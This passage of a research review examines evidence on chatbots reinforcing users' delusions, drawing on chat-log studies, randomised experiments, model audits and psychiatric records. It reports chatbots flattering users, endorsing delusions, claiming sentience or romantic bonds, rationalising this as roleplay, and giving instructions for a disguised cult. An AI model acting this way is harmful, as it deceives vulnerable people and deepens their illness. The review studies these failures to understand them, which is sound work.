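When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued afterward for more than twice as long, on average, as it did after other messages. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or ascribed grand significance to the user.

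The regression in effect shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, which doesn't establish that they keep people talking. It adjusts for a message's position, and when two messages are both halfway through their conversations, more remains after one only because its conversation is longer overall. Romance might prolong a conversation, people might express it only after talking for a long time, or lonely users might both talk longer and express more romance. One participant supplied 31% of all the messages, and the regression does not adjust for differences between participants, so that person's habits could have a large influence on the result. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they found correlations, and these cannot show that any company trained its chatbot to prolong conversations.

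Sycophancy may not be the main thing that keeps a spiral going, either. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, modelled how delusional content passes between messages. They divided sycophancy into mirroring the user's beliefs and reinforcing them. The strongest influence was the chatbot's own earlier messages. Once it had said something delusional, it tended to stay consistent with that. A chatbot might therefore agree at first because of its training and continue because its earlier answers are still part of the conversation.

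### Experiments with sycophantic chatbots

Randomised experiments can show how people would have responded to a less agreeable chatbot, which chat logs can't. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the disapproving one (about one point on a seven-point scale). They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They rated the answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

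These results support both halves of the argument, because people preferred the answers that made them more certain. None of the traits the researchers measured, such as personality or attitude to AI, significantly changed the effect. The published version, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), includes a third experiment and 2,405 people in all. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that people were still influenced by an answer when they knew it came from an AI.

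However, the comparison was with a chatbot instructed to disapprove. Without a group that talked to no chatbot, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from approval making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included such a group in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market, and asked which way they were leaning. People then made their decision either without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

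The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who talked to it moved away from their leaning, and the gap between those leaning in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the gap to grow. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, so sycophancy had an effect, but people who used it still ended up no further apart than people who decided alone. This is probably because the chatbots also gave useful information, which outweighed the flattery. That is reassuring about investment decisions, but less so about an invented theory of physics, where the chatbot may have no useful information to offset its praise.

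People also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. This fits Cheng and colleagues' results if people prefer approval to condemnation but tire of heavy flattery. In that case, a company that followed its users' preferences might stop at a moderate level of sycophancy, though someone who thinks he is a prophet may not share the average user's preference.

The evidence is mixed for political beliefs, which people hold more firmly than a view about an investment. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments on four political topics with 3,285 people. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots because they felt validated, and that the researchers warn of "echo chambers". But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard chatbots in these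 experiments had no effect on political attitudes, and that chatbots instructed to agree or disagree only sometimes had an effect.

Sycophancy can also do harm by leaving mistaken beliefs uncorrected. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had novices solve problems with either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot and tested their understanding before and after. The main difference was that the less sycophantic chatbot corrected more wrong beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that short conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, so chatbots can shift stubborn beliefs too. An agreeable chatbot may therefore harm someone with a delusion partly by failing to challenge it.

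The effects in all these experiments fell far short of delusion. Participants became somewhat surer that they had been right in an argument, or held a political opinion more strongly, but no one came to believe they had woken a conscious machine. Cheng and colleagues' conversations lasted eight exchanges, while the longest in Moore and colleagues' logs ran to 5,067 messages. Cheng and colleagues also did not test whether people changed their minds when shown contrary evidence, and resistance to such evidence is what distinguishes a delusion from ordinary overconfidence.

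## The view that users steer the chatbot or were already vulnerable

Users can shape what a chatbot says, and experiments in which researchers set how agreeable it is leave this out. One of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' chat logs used a chatbot for sexual roleplay and asked it for a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one about a character who was "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". The user pasted this into many new conversations, revising it along the way, and the chatbot told the user, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

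### Who leads the conversation

Someone who thinks the user is the main cause can explain this case without mentioning approval. A language model continues the text it is given. If that text is a love story, the most likely next message is a loving one, and if the user writes as a prophet, the most likely reply is one a disciple would write. The same user could have gotten different responses by writing differently.

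Romantic messages in the logs fit this account. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. But their chart caption calls these figures odds ratios, and odds rise faster than probabilities. If the chance of a romantic reply rose from 10% to 45%, the odds would be 7.4 times as high but the probability only 4.5 times as high. Romantic messages also cluster in romantic conversations, some of which the chatbot may have started. Mehta, Moore and colleagues found that the chatbot's own earlier messages influenced it most, which would not happen if it merely mirrored the user.

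The argument that chatbots follow the user's lead challenges only one part of the common explanation, the claim that human-feedback training is responsible. A chatbot that tells a user it is conscious because he has written it that way is still validating him at the expense of accuracy, which this report calls sycophancy. But a base model, which has not been trained to please anyone, would also continue a love story, and Yao and colleagues found that base models already lean towards a claim in the user's question.

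Users often want a chatbot to follow their lead. A novelist who asks for a ghost story, for example, doesn't want a reminder that ghosts aren't real. This becomes a problem when the user no longer treats the story as fiction but the chatbot carries on with it. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) read the reasoning that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model wrote before answering real users with delusions. This reasoning frequently justified going along with the users by treating the conversation as fiction or roleplay. In one case the model wrote that it could not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love.

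But a chatbot can refuse the role a user gives it, and users can steer it more easily in some directions than in others. In one of the simulated conversations in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), the user gave the chatbot a name and called it a soulmate. The chatbot refused both. When the user spoke of joining it in its world, it responded to this as a possible suicide threat and gave contact details for help. By the twelfth message it told the user to call emergency services immediately. But when another simulated user disguised a cult as a plan for a commune, the chatbot gave clear instructions, and every model in the study did badly on that scenario.

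### The same messages sent to different chatbots

If users do all the steering, different chatbots should respond similarly to the same user. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* with a script of 30 messages, one for each day of an imagined month. It begins with a stressed man asking whether companies track his data. By day 10 he asks whether people like him are targets of a coordinated effort to alter their thoughts, and by day 13 he suspects that his family is repeating planted messages. The researchers sent the script to 15 models in late 2025, and four trained psychology students rated every reply.

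Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 began to treat the messages as possible signs of mental illness on day 3, Claude Opus 4.5 on day 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on day 6. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took 7 or 14 days, depending on the version, and GPT-4o took 22. Four models never did, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Two successive versions of Claude Sonnet therefore gave the same man very different replies. Sterna and colleagues ran each model only once, so the exact days could easily differ in another run. They think Haiku 4.5 reacted too early, because on day 3 the man had only slept badly and worried about being watched.

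The man in the script never reacts to what he reads, which keeps the comparison fair but means that a bad reply can't lead him to ask a worse question. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit published in April, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) let the conversation develop. They took 14 opening messages from an earlier test, SpiralBench, on topics such as vaccine conspiracies, signs hidden in everyday noise and a moment when "I AM THE AXIS". Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusion but was not to be the main instigator. The researchers ran each opening for 20 exchanges with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's developer interface, for a total of 56 conversations.

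Two research assistants marked each instance of a behaviour in a reply and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The scores below are the average total per reply, so a reply with two moderate instances counts as 4.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, developer interface | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, developer interface | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Praises or flatters the user | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
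| Pushes back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Refers the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than a third as much as GPT-4o, but still praised users about half as much. The two models referred users to help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly in the first few exchanges, while GPT-5 did so increasingly towards the end, when the user needed it more. The research assistants' ratings agreed only moderately, but the main results didn't change when a language model was the judge.

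GPT-4o also scored nearly twice as high for reinforcing delusions when used through the developer interface as it did in ChatGPT, although OpenAI describes the two as the same model or close to it. In August 2025, GPT-5's harmful behaviours through the developer interface outweighed its helpful ones roughly tenfold, but by October the ratio had reversed. A result for a named model may therefore apply only to the product and month tested.

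*DelusionEval*, from August 2026, covers newer models. Moore and colleagues took 589 conversation excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, from 18 real users who had experienced delusions and harm. For each user message, they gave the model the original conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply, so the model never saw its own earlier replies. Another model judged whether each reply showed the behaviour being tested, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient.

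| Replies | Share with delusional content |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | about 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

The fair comparison is between GPT-5.4's 15.6% and the 50.3% for GPT-4o when run again, which is still a large improvement. The 86.2% is a poor baseline because the researchers picked these stretches for their harmful original replies, so almost any second attempt would look better, as GPT-4o's own does. The original chatbots may also have had access to memories of earlier conversations, which the test left out.

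Newer models did not always do better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a bond with the user in 27% of replies, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These models were recent when the researchers tested them, but the companies have since released others.

The earlier conversation does affect a chatbot's replies, as the steering argument predicts. When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 another 100 messages of earlier conversation, the share of delusional replies rose by about 4 percentage points, even after controlling for how delusional the chatbot's earlier messages had been. This fits John Torous's suspicion that safeguards weaken in long conversations. But GPT-5.4 still usually didn't endorse the delusion, even though it was continuing conversations in which another chatbot already had.

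When chatbots reply differently to the same messages, the user cannot be the cause of the difference. These tests therefore rule out the strong form of the steering argument, which holds that any chatbot would have gone along with whatever these users said. They don't show which part of a chatbot's development is responsible. Kirgis and colleagues note that even versions built on the same language model can differ in supervised fine-tuning, human-feedback training, hidden instructions and safety filters, and that OpenAI may pass a sensitive conversation in ChatGPT to a different model. Researchers would have to test copies of one model, saved after each stage of training, on delusional conversations to find which stage is responsible. Yang and colleagues had such copies but tested them on other kinds of sycophancy.

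Users also have some choice over which chatbot they talk to. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that the new model lacked the old one's rapport with them and couldn't follow the private language they had developed with it. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying customers. People who want an agreeable chatbot can find one, and the company has a reason to keep it available, which supports both the steering argument and the approval argument.

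### Illness before the chatbot

Even if chatbots differ, they might do serious harm only to people who were already ill or close to it. The best clinical evidence comes from *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), a search of 215,712 patients' records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for mentions of AI between December 2022 and April 2026. It found 73 relevant cases among people with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. In 28 of these, or 0.013% of all patients, chatbot use had apparently worsened the psychosis. Another 17 had used a chatbot for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

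Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 ordinary users. A first psychotic episode is often not a first psychiatric problem, so the first-episode patients were not necessarily well before they started talking to a chatbot. Among all 28 patients, 24 had a history of outpatient treatment, 25 had taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. Only four had no outpatient history, so at least 13 of the 17 first-episode patients had one. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

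These numbers support the vulnerability argument, but the patients who used chatbots without apparent harm also had psychotic disorders, and 14 of those 17 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The two groups did not differ significantly on any measure of psychiatric history. A history of illness may therefore raise the risk without explaining why chatbots harm some patients and not others. However, the groups are small enough to hide a real difference. Doctors may also question patients more closely about their habits during a first episode, which would inflate the 61%.

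For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025) searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. According to PsyPost, they found 181 matching notes about 126 patients. Chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients, including 11 whose delusions it might have worsened. Everyone in the sample was already a psychiatric patient, so the study can't show what happens to people without a history of mental illness.

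In 2023, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. He has since said, in Aarhus University's *New research*, that chatbots seem to help consolidate grandiose delusions and paranoia, and that they are risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. But he and his colleagues stress that they have not shown causation, Neuroscience News reports, and some of their patients used chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms. Østergaard also thinks the cases are only "the tip of the iceberg", because a case is recorded only if the patient mentions the chatbot and someone writes it down.

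OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users counts possible signs of psychosis or mania whatever their cause, and Au Yeung and colleagues note that nobody outside the company has validated it. The figure can't show how much harm ChatGPT causes without a background rate, which is the share of the same users who would have shown such signs that week without ChatGPT. If 0.5% of users have a psychotic or bipolar illness anyway, and one in seven of them writes something that reveals it in a given week, they would account for the whole 0.07% even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone. If the background rate were 0.03%, more than half the figure would need another explanation.

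Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013% is the share of mental-health patients whose notes recorded a harmful interaction over more than three years. They suggest that it "converges" with OpenAI's estimate, but that estimate measures something different, the share of all users who showed possible signs of illness in a single week.

### Trigger, symptom or coincidence

A person's existing vulnerability doesn't rule out the chatbot as a contributing cause. Stephan Taylor, who chairs the psychiatry department at Michigan Medicine, explains in the University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* that psychosis often begins after an event such as a first experience with a strong drug, a breakup or the loss of a job in a person with an underlying vulnerability. Most people who go through a breakup don't become psychotic, but for someone who does, the breakup may have determined when the psychosis happened,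 or whether it happened at all. A chatbot could have the same effect on a vulnerable person.

A chatbot could also make an existing episode worse. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania came from drug use. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions, and it contradicted medical advice. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health) summarises a New York Times survey of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. One of them, a Vanderbilt psychologist, had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. Some of those seven may also be among the hospital's 28 cases.

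The vulnerability argument has the most difficulty explaining cases in people with no known history, including Brooks, Torres and the three previously healthy patients at Vanderbilt. Its defenders can reply that "no known history" often means only that nobody recorded one. Early psychosis can look like stress, poor sleep or withdrawal for months before anyone calls a doctor. Patients may also mention that they use a chatbot but leave out what they told it, a gap that *The Parallel Consultation* describes as missing clinical evidence.

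Early illness may cause heavy chatbot use. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma mentions a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers when manic. The showers don't cause the mania, and long nights with a chatbot might likewise be an early sign of an episode. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no risk factors, but he doesn't rule it out.

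A case from Montreal shows how hard it can be to tell whether chatbot use is a cause or a symptom of delusions. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a "mission". He held these beliefs before he began spending evenings with a chatbot, so the chatbot didn't start his illness. But he improved little after six weeks of medication, while his time online grew from a few hours of games and social media to most evenings alone with the chatbot. The chatbot may have kept the delusion going, or he may have turned to it because the medication wasn't working.

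Delusions drew on new technology long before chatbots, as the "air loom" shows. Nielsen and Osler argue that culture supplies the content of a delusion while its form, such as grandeur or persecution, stays the same. On this view, someone who would once have heard from angels now hears from ChatGPT. They also suspect that many of the famous cases are episodes of acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions appear suddenly, often with no obvious cause, and clear up within days or weeks. These episodes occurred before chatbots existed, and with hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, some will inevitably happen during a conversation with it.

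Coincidence better explains why some psychotic people talk to chatbots than what the chatbots say back. If a chatbot confirms a delusion for weeks, the delusion's content could have come from the surrounding culture, but the confirmation came from the chatbot. Judging whether that confirmation made the illness worse requires knowing the order of events. Psychiatrists at UCSF plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. They could then check whether symptoms came before the heavy chatbot use and whether they grew faster after the chatbot began to agree.

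### Isolation and the sense of what is real

Another objection is that everyone in this dispute focuses too much on beliefs. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people are harms in themselves and may come before a crisis. These harms can occur even if the chatbot says nothing false.

Nielsen and Osler take this further with what they call existential drift, a gradual change in a person's sense of what is real and ordinary. They argue that people keep a shared sense of reality partly because others, who see the world from their own positions, correct, add to or resist one's view. A chatbot has no position of its own, but it feels enough like company that the user may not notice the lack. Someone who discusses every suspicion about his colleagues with a chatbot could feel that he had talked it over with somebody, while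 his sense of reality moved further from everyone else's. This could happen even if he isn't psychotic and doesn't hold any particular delusion.

Nielsen and Osler offer no way to measure this drift, and their explanation still includes sycophancy, so it adds to the common account more than it replaces it. But it suggests that teaching a chatbot to disagree may not be enough. In Sterna and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated the man's messages as signs of illness from day 21. It comforted him and offered to help, but in 30 days it never suggested that he spend less time talking to it.
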